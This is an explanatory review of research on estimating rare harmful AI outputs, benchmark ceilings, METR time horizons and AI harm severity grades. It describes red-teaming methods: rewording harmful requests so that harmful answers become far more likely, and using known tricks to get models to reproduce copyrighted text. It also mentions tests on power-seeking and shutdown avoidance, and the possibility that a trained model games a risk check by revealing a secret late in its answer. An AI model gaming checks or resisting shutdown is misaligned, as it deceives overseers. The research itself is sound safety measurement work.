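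For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts asking for dangerous information on each of 19 topics. To save computation, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that each of four Claude models would produce one fixed harmful text per topic. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the worst prompt in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution to −log p for all the prompts in the small sample, which is the same as fitting a bell curve to the scores. Its forecasts were off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250, while those from the line through the top ten scores were off by 1.7, a factor of about 50. The log-normal's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line's.

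These two percentages directly test whether a curve fitted to the bulk of the data understates the tail, and here it usually did. However, one method fits a bell curve to all the scores, while the other fits an exponential tail to only ten, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of leaving out ordinary prompts from the effect of assuming a heavier tail. The exponential tail did better, but an exponential tail in ψ is still thin, not heavy in the power-law sense. Close to p = 1, it corresponds to a power law in the distance from the ceiling, as the Hill curve does.

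Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the line's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude and the log-normal's by only 0.08. More prompts make the estimates of the log-normal's centre and width more precise, but this does not help if the tail has another shape.

The difference was even larger when Jones and colleagues forecast how many prompts would exceed a given elicitation probability. The line's forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average. The log-normal's were off by a factor of about 2,000 with 100 prompts and 11,000 with 1,000 prompts. The log-normal's forecasts seem to get worse with more data partly because the researchers forecast only events that were too rare for the sample, so larger samples came with rarer events, which are harder to forecast.

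Even the better method made some very large errors. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer who relied on a single forecast would need to allow a wide margin for error.

Two further experiments used more realistic measures. In the first, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku on some topics and counted those that contained useful information. Many, though not all, of the tails were roughly straight, and the average error in the worst-prompt forecast was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In the second, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with up to 100,000 different sets of developer instructions. The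 average error was 0.06 for the line and 0.12 for the log-normal. When the researchers averaged over random groups of questions, the two methods did about equally well.

A deployment can be risky even if no single prompt in it is risky. If 500,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is above 99%. No individual prompt would stand out in testing, and a forecast of the worst prompt's elicitation probability would look reassuring.

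### When the straight line fails

Jones and colleagues drew their small and large samples from the same source, and the large one was at most 1,000 times bigger. Real users send many kinds of prompts, some too rare to appear in a test.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, repeated the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that a model's answer began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

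Their analysis divides the forecast error into three parts, one of which is noise from fitting a line to a handful of scores. The usual way of placing those scores on the graph makes the line too steep on average and the forecast too high, which may be why Jones's forecasts were too low only 34% of the time.

Curvature causes another part of the error. If scores have a heavier tail than an exponential, they rise faster than the line and the forecast is too low. If the tail is lighter, the forecast is too high. The line is not exact for a normal, log-normal, power-law or bounded distribution of scores. With a normal or log-normal, the error from curvature shrinks relative to the noise as the sample grows, but it can still matter at the sample sizes people use. With a power law, a larger sample does not remove the problem.

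The remaining part comes from rare types of prompt, and it always makes the forecast too low. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, the model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were of an unusually effective type. A sample of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of this type, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. When the sample contains none, its ten highest scores describe only the ordinary prompts, and no formula can recover the missing type from them.

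Schwarzer and Niekum therefore proposed changing the model instead of the forecast. They trained it to make its highest-risk answers more like the rest, and the squared forecast error in the password experiment fell by a factor of about 60. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They cautioned that a model could learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer, where the score would not detect it. They checked full answers and found no sign of this in their models.

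These results narrow the earlier finding. A fit to the bulk of the scores can underestimate how bad the worst prompts are, and so can a fit to the top ten scores when the prompts come from several very different groups. The prompts in Jones's main experiment were more alike than real ones because one model wrote all the prompts on each topic from the same instructions. That probably made the tail easier to extrapolate.

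### Estimating rare answers without waiting for them

A forecast of this kind needs accurate elicitation probabilities, and measuring low probabilities takes many samples. If p is one in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 500 sampled answers will contain no harmful one.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much harmful output a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any added tricks, to five safety-trained models. They generated one answer to each request by always choosing the most probable next piece of text, and then sampled 10,000 answers at random. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

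| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 look almost equally safe in the middle column, but over 10,000 answers, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to nearly three times as many requests as Phi-4 did. Phi-4 still refused most of the requests every time. The averages near zero hid a large difference in how many requests succeeded rarely rather than never.

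Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid taking 10,000 samples. They modified each model to make a copy that gives harmful answers more often, sampled from the copy, and weighted each harmful answer by how probable it was under the original model relative to the copy. For example, if half of the copy's answers are harmful and each is 5,000 times less probable under the original, the estimate for the original is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

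They then asked another model to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.0002 in the original wording and 0.45 in the worst rewording. For a request to Phi-4, it rose from 5 × 10^(−12) to 0.0015. Both increases are for the most harmful of 25 rewordings, so they overstate the effect of a typical one. The estimate of 5 × 10^(−12) is also far too small to check with 10,000 samples. Even so, the results show that testing only one wording of a request can give a misleading estimate of its risk.

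Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the requests at random, so both groups must have included versions of almost every question. The test shows that the method can make predictions about new wordings of familiar questions, but it is little evidence that the method can do so for new subjects.

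This kind of importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, and its estimates depend on a judge that can make mistakes. Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more general framework for estimating and exploring rare outputs. According to Angell and colleagues, the framework has so far been used to measure readability in a model trained on the TinyStories data set. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes that precise estimates for single events could serve as inputs to forecasts like Jones's.

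Companies usually keep the weights of commercial models private, so Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, developed a method that needs only prompts and answers. It uses the vocabulary of a separate small model to convert random numbers into short strings of text fragments, then sends these to the model under test. It keeps the tenth of the prompts that produced the most extreme answers, generates variations whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeats. Each step makes the target ten times rarer, so three steps reach events with a probability of around one in 1,000, and a fourth set of prompts can resolve rarer ones.

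They studied two kinds of answers: those of at least 20,000 tokens (the fragments in which models process text) and those that consist almost entirely of repetition. Ten open-weight models produced both kinds, and each estimate required 200 to 3,700 answers. On the same distribution of prompts, the probability of an overlong answer across these models ranged from 0.0013 for one Nemotron model to 1 for Phi-4-reasoning. It was 0.013 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0003 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both at their high reasoning settings.

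Some estimates changed a lot with the source of the prompts. For another Nemotron model, the probability of an overlong answer was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.93% with prompts built from a small Qwen model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn that their figures allow comparisons on a fixed set of prompts but do not estimate how often users will see the behaviour. They checked four settings against plain sampling and the averages agreed, but they did not check the much lower probabilities.

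Answer length measures how extreme each event is, which a count of harmful answers does not. Each step in the procedure gives a point on the distribution of lengths. For OLMo-3-7B, with prompts from its own vocabulary, one answer in 10 exceeded 479 tokens and one in 100 exceeded 992, which corresponds to a local tail index of about 3.2. Extending that power law to 20,000 tokens gives a probability below one in a million. The experiment's estimate was 0.00385, about 5,000 times higher.

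This gap is too large to be ordinary sampling error. Some answers probably get stuck and keep going until something stops them, forming a separate group that can't be predicted from the shorter answers. The experiment stopped them at 20,003 tokens, so their natural lengths are unknown. Their total cost could depend heavily on that limit.

### From frequent failures to large harms

Unlike the experiments on length, most experiments in this research record only whether an answer was correct or harmful. The judge in Angell's study could give five grades, but the researchers counted both of the top two as harmful, so the estimates leave out even this limited information about severity. They measure only how often answers are harmful, and measuring severity would require separate data.

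The expected harm from a prompt is the number of times people send it, multiplied by its elicitation probability and by the average harm from one harmful answer. The probability can differ by many orders of magnitude between prompts, but it never exceeds 1. A higher probability can make a large total more likely, but it cannot give the total a heavy tail if the number of uses and the harm from each answer both have thin tails. The very heavy tail in the number of attempts needed does not change this, because it comes from problems and requests on which success is extremely rare, and a request that takes ten million attempts produces less harm per use than one that works immediately.

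A prompt that rarely elicits a harmful answer can produce more of them in total than one that often does, if people send it far more often. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.5 should produce five harmful answers if people send it ten times. A prompt with a probability of one in 10,000 should produce 100 if people send it a million times. A test that looks for the highest elicitation probability would flag only the first prompt. To find the second, a developer has to combine elicitation probabilities with records of what users send. The harm from those 100 answers would still depend on what people do with them.

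## What happened when capability tests ran out of room

*GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's 2026 model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. These scores leave almost no room for a better model to score higher, and they cannot show how far a system is above the ceiling. Measuring that requires a test with more room. METR has twice remeasured its time horizon on such a test, so its results offer the best evidence on what the older tests could not measure.

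### How common ceilings are

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks for language models and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. Their index compares the spread among the top five models with the measurement error. Let s₁ be the best score, s₅ the fifth best and n the number of questions. They estimate the standard error of a score s as

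SE(s) = sqrt(s(1 − s) / √n)

and combine the errors of the first and fifth scores into a standard error for the difference between them, SE_Δ. The index is then

S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ)²)

It equals 1 when the five models have the same score and falls towards 0 as their scores move apart. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high and means the gap between the first and fifth models is at most 0.6 standard errors.

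Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n, where the usual formula for the standard error divides by n, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. The choice makes a large difference. On a test with 10,000 questions, top and fifth scores of 92% and 90% give an index of 0.78. Under the usual formula, the same gap is nearly five standard errors and the index is practically zero. When the researchers tried the usual formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The ranking of the benchmarks changed little, so it is more reliable than the count of 29.

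A high index doesn't prove that a test has run out of room either. Five models that all score about 20% also get a high index, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. So do five equally able models on a test with plenty of room. A high index shows that a benchmark no longer separates the leading models, but not whether the cause is the benchmark or the models.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Saturation affected 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old, though the rise with age was not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. The smaller error also makes real differences between models easier to detect.

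Two other supposed safeguards against saturation showed little effect. Benchmarks with secret questions were about as saturated as public ones, although only four of the 60 kept their questions secret. Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference. But benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

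Time horizons are also subject to ceilings. Hours have no upper limit, but METR estimates them from pass-or-fail results on its existing tasks, which have a maximum length.

In a March 2026 note, METR describes a suite of about 230 tasks, which take people anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. None takes longer than 30 hours. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. Each AI model typically attempts each task eight times, and METR fits a curve to the model's results:

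P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β). METR gives less weight to each task in a large family, so that twenty versions of one problem do not count as twenty separate problems. To get the confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples families, tasks and attempts from its data and refits the curve each time.

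An AI system with a 50% chance of success at a given task length may still consistently succeed or fail on many individual tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's attempts at a task had the same result, compared with the 60% or so expected from METR's curves if attempts were independent. Further attempts at the same task therefore add little information, and the precision of a long horizon depends mainly on how many different long tasks the suite contains.

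The curve also doesn't show how the risk of failure changes during a task. A model might run a steady risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, or it might make most of its mistakes early and then be fairly safe. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which re-analysed 41,629 runs from METR's first public data release and 24,008 from the second, argues that repeated runs can identify this pattern but time-horizon curves cannot. Anyone who extends a horizon past the longest task has to assume something about how the risk changes, because a steady risk makes very long tasks much harder than a falling one does.

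### An interval that opens upwards

Claude Opus 4.6 reached the limits of the suite in February 2026. METR put its 50% horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which runs from the estimate divided by 2.3 to 5.5 times the estimate.

The interval is lopsided because the data constrain its lower end better than its upper end. Many tasks take a few hours or less, and the model's results on them rule out a short horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the suite has far fewer very long tasks and that more of their human completion times are guesses. The top of the interval, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from the assumed shape of the curve and no task in the suite could test it directly.

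METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated and said that measuring stronger models would require longer tasks. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Readers could tell from the notice which results to distrust, which they could not do from a bare score of 99%.

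### Errors that make the horizon too long

METR's March 2026 note found that most reasonable changes to its method lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, and many raised their 80% horizons. The lower 50% horizons are the opposite of what we might expect if a ceiling made the best models look weaker than they are.

One reason is that a model's failures on trivial tasks can lengthen its estimated horizon. Suppose a model passes 75% of four-hour tasks. If β is 1, its curve falls to 50% at 12 hours. If β is 0.6, the curve is flatter and falls to 50% at 25 hours. With a 12-hour horizon and a β of 1, the model should fail a one-minute task only about once in 700 attempts. If it fails more often, a lower β fits those failures better, and the flatter curve gives a longer horizon.

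METR demonstrated the effect by counting every Opus 4.6 result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This improved the model's results, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR had also been using a penalty that made all the curves slightly too flat. Removing it in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Errors in the human times can have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by people are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to include many whose times are too high, because an overestimate moves a task up the list. A model that passes these tasks gets credit for longer work than it did. METR added noise to the times, measured how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to a case with no noise. This suggested that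 removing the errors would lower the horizon by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

A few tasks can also change a model's estimated time horizon a great deal. Without the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traces most of the difference to public tasks in machine-learning engineering. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

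At least one correction lengthens METR's time horizons instead of shortening them. METR bases its human task times only on successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also accounted for failed attempts and got horizons 28% to 47% longer.

| Change to the method | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Remove the mistaken penalty | Down by up to 20% for recent models |
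| Use another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% for recent models |
| Leave out public tasks | Down by 40% for Opus 4.6, usually a change of 5% to 10% for others |
| Treat all tasks over 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | Down by 10% to 15% for recent models |
| Correct for noise in human times | Down by about 30% for leading models, very uncertain |
| Count failed human attempts (ErnestScribbler) | Up by 28% to 47% |

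These effects overlap, so they cannot be added together. METR expects reasonable changes to leave most estimates inside the published intervals, and it considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Opus 4.6's apparent outlier result near the ceiling could therefore be partly a product of the method.

The growth rate is much more stable than the individual horizons. In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10%. If all human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. Such an error could arise if METR gave harder tasks to more capable people, who would finish them faster than the people given easier tasks would have, but ErnestScribbler could not test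 this.

### A suite with longer tasks

In January 2026, METR replaced its task suite for the first time, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new values generally lay within the old confidence intervals. If one of those models had been far more capable than the old suite could measure, its horizon should have jumped. However, the new suite still had no task above 30 hours, so it could reveal only moderate differences.

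The November 2026 update was a tougher test because it added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week. It also says that the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and that the exponential trend has not broken.

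In December 2025, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart, with a horizon that Cotra gives as about five hours. If the old trend had continued with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would have grown to roughly 42 hours, about a working week, by the November update 11 months later. With a doubling time of six and a half months, close to the average Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025, it would have grown to only about 16 hours.

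The 3.6-month rate presumably reflects the newer models as well, so the close match is not independent confirmation. Finishing tasks of a certain length is also a looser description than a 50% horizon. But a hidden outlier with ten times the expected horizon would have reached about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, far above the trend.

Cotra's forecasts offer a check that did not use the later results. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, roughly a working week. By March, Cotra considered the forecasts much too conservative. Progress was faster than this well-informed forecaster expected, but a shorter doubling time explains that without any model being exceptional.

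The new suite also brings a new risk of error because task length may not track difficulty evenly. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why tasks longer than 30 hours should become harder for AI at the same rate as shorter ones. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. If it were similarly flat between 30 and 300 hours, a small gain in ability could increase a model's time horizon tenfold and make it look like an extreme outlier on a chart. If difficulty rose unusually steeply over the same range, a large gain in ability would barely move the horizon.

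To detect such stretches, Nguyen and Fithian estimate each task's difficulty from the AI systems' results and plot it against the human time. They replace METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of time with a flexible curve. On families of tasks left out of the fitting, the curve's predictions had lower average errors than the straight line's on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the result does not settle the horizons of the strongest models. Checking difficulty this way would be more useful on very long tasks, where a bend in the curve could produce a false outlier or hide a real one.

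Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the full title of their November post that capabilities are getting harder to measure. This is partly because the tasks are longer. The estimated human completion times for METR's new tasks are far longer than those in the old suite, and estimates are a weaker basis for a unit of measurement than timed attempts.

### Tasks that need judgement

The November update also included tasks with no simple way to check the answer. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

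Tasks that can be scored automatically are easier to include in a benchmark. They are also easier to train models on, because developers can reward correct answers. Automatic scoring may therefore have increased both the number of coding tasks in METR's suite and the models' success at them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the article, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

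Given these results, a week-long time horizon on tasks with checkable answers does not mean that a model can do a week of research that depends on choosing the right question. Low scores on judgement tasks also do not show that models have similar judgement. If none of the designs is useful, every model scores at the bottom of the scale, which hides differences between models as completely as a ceiling would.

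### From no successes to nothing but successes

Scores on a test can rise from the minimum to the maximum between two models. Suppose evaluators test two AI models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The older model fails in every run, and the newer one succeeds in every run.

A change in score from 0% to 100% can come from either a small or an enormous improvement in ability. An attack on a network has many steps, and a model that cannot manage one of them fails every time. A newer model that can manage that step may succeed every time. In terms of the Hill curve, the range has a very high n, so the score rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 over a narrow span of ability. The two scores therefore don't show how far the older model fell short of what the range requires, or how far the newer one exceeds it.

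Measures without a fixed upper limit can still show differences between models once the success rate has reached its maximum. On a cyber range, evaluators could record the cost of each successful attack, which could fall as models improve. OpenAI reports the time per task for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The difference in time would still be visible if both models had passed every task. However, cost and time cannot fall below zero, and they depend on prices and computing speed as well as ability.

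### Joining capped tests into one scale

No single benchmark has room for every model from GPT-2 onwards. Item response theory offers a way to connect many benchmarks, each useful over a different range. Ho and colleagues built their capability scale this way. In their approach, the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where a is the steepness of that benchmark's curve. The fitting procedure looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once.

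The connection comes from models that have informative scores on two benchmarks. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has a difficulty of 1.5, both with a slope of 3. Three models then have these expected scores:

| Model's capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 95.3% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 81.8% |

No single benchmark measures both the weakest and the strongest model well. But the easy benchmark shows how far the middle model is above the weakest, and the hard one shows how far the strongest is above the middle. Adding the two distances places the strongest model two units above the weakest. With enough overlapping benchmarks, the chain can continue upwards, because the formula has no upper limit.

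The chain assumes, among other things, that capability is a single quantity, so that a model's strength in mathematics and its strength in programming rise together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that this is too simple. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a version of the scale in different units, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra led that index with a score of 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. When Epoch AI used only mathematics benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra scored 170. On software engineering alone, it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, so the order of the top two models depends on the mix of benchmarks.

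The formula also assumes that scores can approach 100%. Suppose faulty answers in a benchmark cap scores at 97%, and a model scores 96%. An analyst who assumes a ceiling of 100% and uses a slope of 3 would place the model 0.46 units too low. Under the conversion that Ho and colleagues estimated between their scale and METR's, this would shorten the implied time horizon by a factor of 5.5. An informative score on a harder benchmark would reduce the error, but a model that has saturated every benchmark in the collection has no such score.

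Even without such errors, the distances between models depend on the assumed logistic shape. Nguyen and Fithian point out that Ho and colleagues do not measure capability in an outside unit such as human time, which lets them combine many kinds of benchmark but makes the result harder to interpret.

Nguyen and Fithian's model estimates an ability for each AI system from its pattern of successes in METR's data, and separately converts that ability into hours. After a simple rescaling, the abilities nearly match METR's published horizons, more closely than the model's estimates in hours do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growth in ability even where its readings in hours are off. The match is stronger evidence for the trend than for any claim about how many hours of work the leading model can do.

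Analysts use the capability index to extend METR's horizons to newer models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the resulting 80% horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. For the same models, the extended horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading model on 1 September 2026, the extension gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which puts the internal horizon at about 12 minutes.

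The gap is large, but some of it may come from tasks that no model could complete, because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to them. If 10% of a company's tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed at eight out of nine of the others to reach 80% overall. With a β of 1, that halves its 80% horizon. If 20% are impossible, no model has an 80% horizon, however capable it is. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. Part of the gap could also arise because real work is less clearly specified than benchmark tasks.

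Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar shortfall at Epoch AI. Six models attempted tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Even the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's open-ended index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short on this work, which was outside the benchmarks that make up the index.

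### A heavy tail or a fast-moving average

A rapid trend can produce numbers that look like a heavy tail even if no model ever departs from it. Suppose developers release models at a steady rate for three years and every model lies exactly on a trend that doubles every 3.6 months. There are ten doublings in that time, so the horizon grows from h₀ to 1,024 × h₀. If h₁ is the final horizon, the share of models with a horizon above x is

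P(h > x) = ln(h₁ / x) / ln(h₁ / h₀)

The newest tenth of the models would account for half of the total hours. This is nearly as concentrated as the US city population, about 60% of which lives in the largest tenth of cities. But the spread in horizons comes entirely from the models' release dates, whereas the cities all exist at the same time. Someone who pooled the models and ignored their dates could easily mistake progress over time for a heavy tail.

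A better test compares each model with others released at about the same time. So far, the results suggest that the old suite became too short because nearly all leading models were improving quickly, and there is no sign that it hid one model far ahead of the rest. Most models stayed within their old intervals on METR's January 2026 suite, and the horizons reported after the November update are close to what a short doubling time predicts. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the leading three models were two points apart.

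However, the absence of outliers is weak evidence against a heavy tail, because there have been so few models. Suppose that horizons, relative to the lowest level expected at each release date, follow a power law with an index of 1.5. About 3% of models would then exceed that level by a factor of ten. A set of 26 models, the number Nguyen and Fithian analysed, would still have a 43% chance of containing no model that extreme. That chance would fall below 5% only with at least 94 independent models. Real models are not independent, because developers build on their own earlier systems and on each other's methods, so 94 real models without an outlier would provide less evidence than this calculation implies.

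## Records of AI harm and the scales that grade it

METR could measure beyond its old ceiling by adding longer tasks. Harm is harder to remeasure because nobody can repeat an accident on a larger scale to see how bad it would get. Many harm scores also have a maximum by design. Counts of deaths and dollar losses have no maximum, but they are incomplete and, for AI, cover only a few years.

### Refusals, passes and failures

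The simplest safety score is a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Other tests measure how often a model gives a harmful answer when attacked. Both count each attempt as a pass or a failure, however much damage the answer could do.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels, such as an industry standard. The other 22 relied on their creators' judgement or a language model's labels, or gave no reason.

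A pass-or-fail test measures how often a model gives harmful answers. If the failure rate on some type of request doubles and people keep sending the same requests, the model will give twice as many harmful answers, but the harm may not double. Yu and colleagues argue, without measuring it, that doubling the failure rate on extremist content may far more than double the harm, because some harms spread through social systems. In other cases, harm could grow more slowly than the failure rate. For example, a second copy of a dangerous recipe adds little harm if the first is already public.

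Refusal rates also leave out how often people make each type of request. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of a benchmark's self-harm prompts and 80.6% of its sexual ones, so it failed nine times as often on the sexual prompts. Yu and colleagues multiplied the failure rates by how often each type of request appears in the WildChat conversations. The expected number of harmful answers per user request was about a thousand times higher for sexual content than for self-harm. They warn that WildChat is not a representative sample, but a gap that large would remain even if the estimates were considerably off.

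Yu and colleagues also estimated the yearly cost of copyright infringement by GPT-4 Turbo. In a benchmark, the model reproduced copyrighted text in 0.6% of attempts that used known tricks for getting round its safeguards. They multiplied this rate by the share of real requests that use such tricks (1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit or payment (0.2%), 3.65 million requests a year and damages of $31,591. The result is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

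The damages figure is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of 202 awards by US courts. The awards vary widely, and two standard deviations above the midpoint on that scale is $2.9 million. If they follow a log-normal distribution, the average award is about $400,000, or about 13 times the midpoint, and the expected liability is close to $180,000 a year. Yu and colleagues wanted to illustrate typical conditions, but an expected loss has to include the rare large awards, even when the tail is thinner than a power law's.

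### What a top grade merges

Security teams rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. The base score reflects how easily an attacker can use the flaw and how much control it gives, but not how many machines run the software. A flaw can therefore score 10 whether the program has 100 users or 100 million.

Scales for AI harm often have five grades. MIT FutureTech, a research group, gave experts a scale with definitions for ten types of harm. Two of the types have numerical limits that are easy to compare:

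| Grade | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |

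An event that killed 1.1 million people and one that killed 1.1 billion would both get a 5, although the second is a thousand times larger. Grade 4 covers both 100 deaths and a million, a ten-thousandfold difference. A financial loss of $30 billion has no grade, because it is too large for grade 4 and too small for grade 5.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged how likely 24 AI risks were to cause harm at each grade between 2025 and 2030. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments added no further safeguards. If one of these outcomes were a death toll above a million, a 10% chance of it would add at least 100,000 expected deaths. The increase would be 300,000 if death tolls above a million followed a power law with an index of 1.5, and 1.1 million if the index were 1.1. The experts' answers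 are consistent with all three figures because the top grade has no upper limit.

### Grades for 1,498 incidents

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of alleged harm or near harm involving AI, and does not judge every claim (Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). The AI Incident Tracker, a project at MIT, uses a language model to grade the severity of each incident. In the original tool, the model first summarised the reports and listed the harms (Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). A second request then graded those harms without the reports' commentary, because the commentary had led to mistakes.

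*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the tracker's data from June 2026, which covered 1,498 incidents. Each incident has grades from 0 to 5 for ten types of harm, with separate grades for direct, indirect and inferred harm of each type. Most grades are low. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were at grade 1 and only 10 were at grade 5.

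Giudici and colleagues treat the grades as ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 3 but by an unknown amount. They measure concentration with indices related to the Gini coefficient. On the main index, environmental harm was the most concentrated type (0.461) and malicious content was the least (0.359). They suggest that the most concentrated types may deserve closer attention, but caution that a high value does not mean greater severity.

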